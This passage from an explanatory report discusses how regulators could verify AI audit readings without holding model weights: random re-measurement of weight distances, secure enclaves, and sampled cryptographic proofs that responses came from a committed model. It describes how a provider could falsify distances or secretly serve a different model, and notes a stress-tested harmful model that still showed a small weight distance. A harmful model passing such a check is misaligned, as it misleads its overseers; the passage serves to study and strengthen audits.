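A dishonest company could invent the distances, so the evaluator would measure a random sample of them again on the company's premises. If the company had falsified 100 of 1,000 distances, a sample of 50 would have about a 99.5% chance of including at least one false distance. The company knows the prompts after they are used once, so the evaluator needs new ones for the next update.

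A secure enclave could replace the visit. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner and can sign a record of which program ran. The company loads the two committed files, the evaluator loads the prompts, and the enclave outputs only the distances. The evaluator has to trust the hardware's maker. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools in general must become more efficient for very large computations.

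None of this proves that users get the committed model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system for that purpose, FlashProve, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves cryptographically that a given response came from it. The software is open source, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. (MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token.)

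Proving every response from a popular assistant would take too much computing, but proving a sample might be feasible. If the company proved one response in 1,000, it would need about 7% to 9.5% more computing. If it secretly used another model for 1% of requests, an auditor who demanded proofs for 300 random responses would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that the company could not prove. The auditor has to pick the responses after the company has sent them. Otherwise, the company could use the right model only for those.

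The same kind of proof could in principle cover the drift reading, because activations are intermediate steps of the calculation that the system already proves. Running two versions on 1,000 prompts takes 2,000 runs. At FlashProve's overhead, proving them would take as much computation as 140,000 to 190,000 ordinary runs, which is less than a fifth of a day's computation for an assistant with a million conversations a day. This estimate assumes that the overhead stays the same, and someone would still have to build and check such a system.

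With commitments, fresh inputs and proofs, a regulator could be nearly certain that a reading was correct without holding the weights. The regulator would still have to decide how much the reading shows about the model's safety. For example, Lu and colleagues could have correctly proved the small weight distance of their stress-tested model this way, even though the model was harmful.
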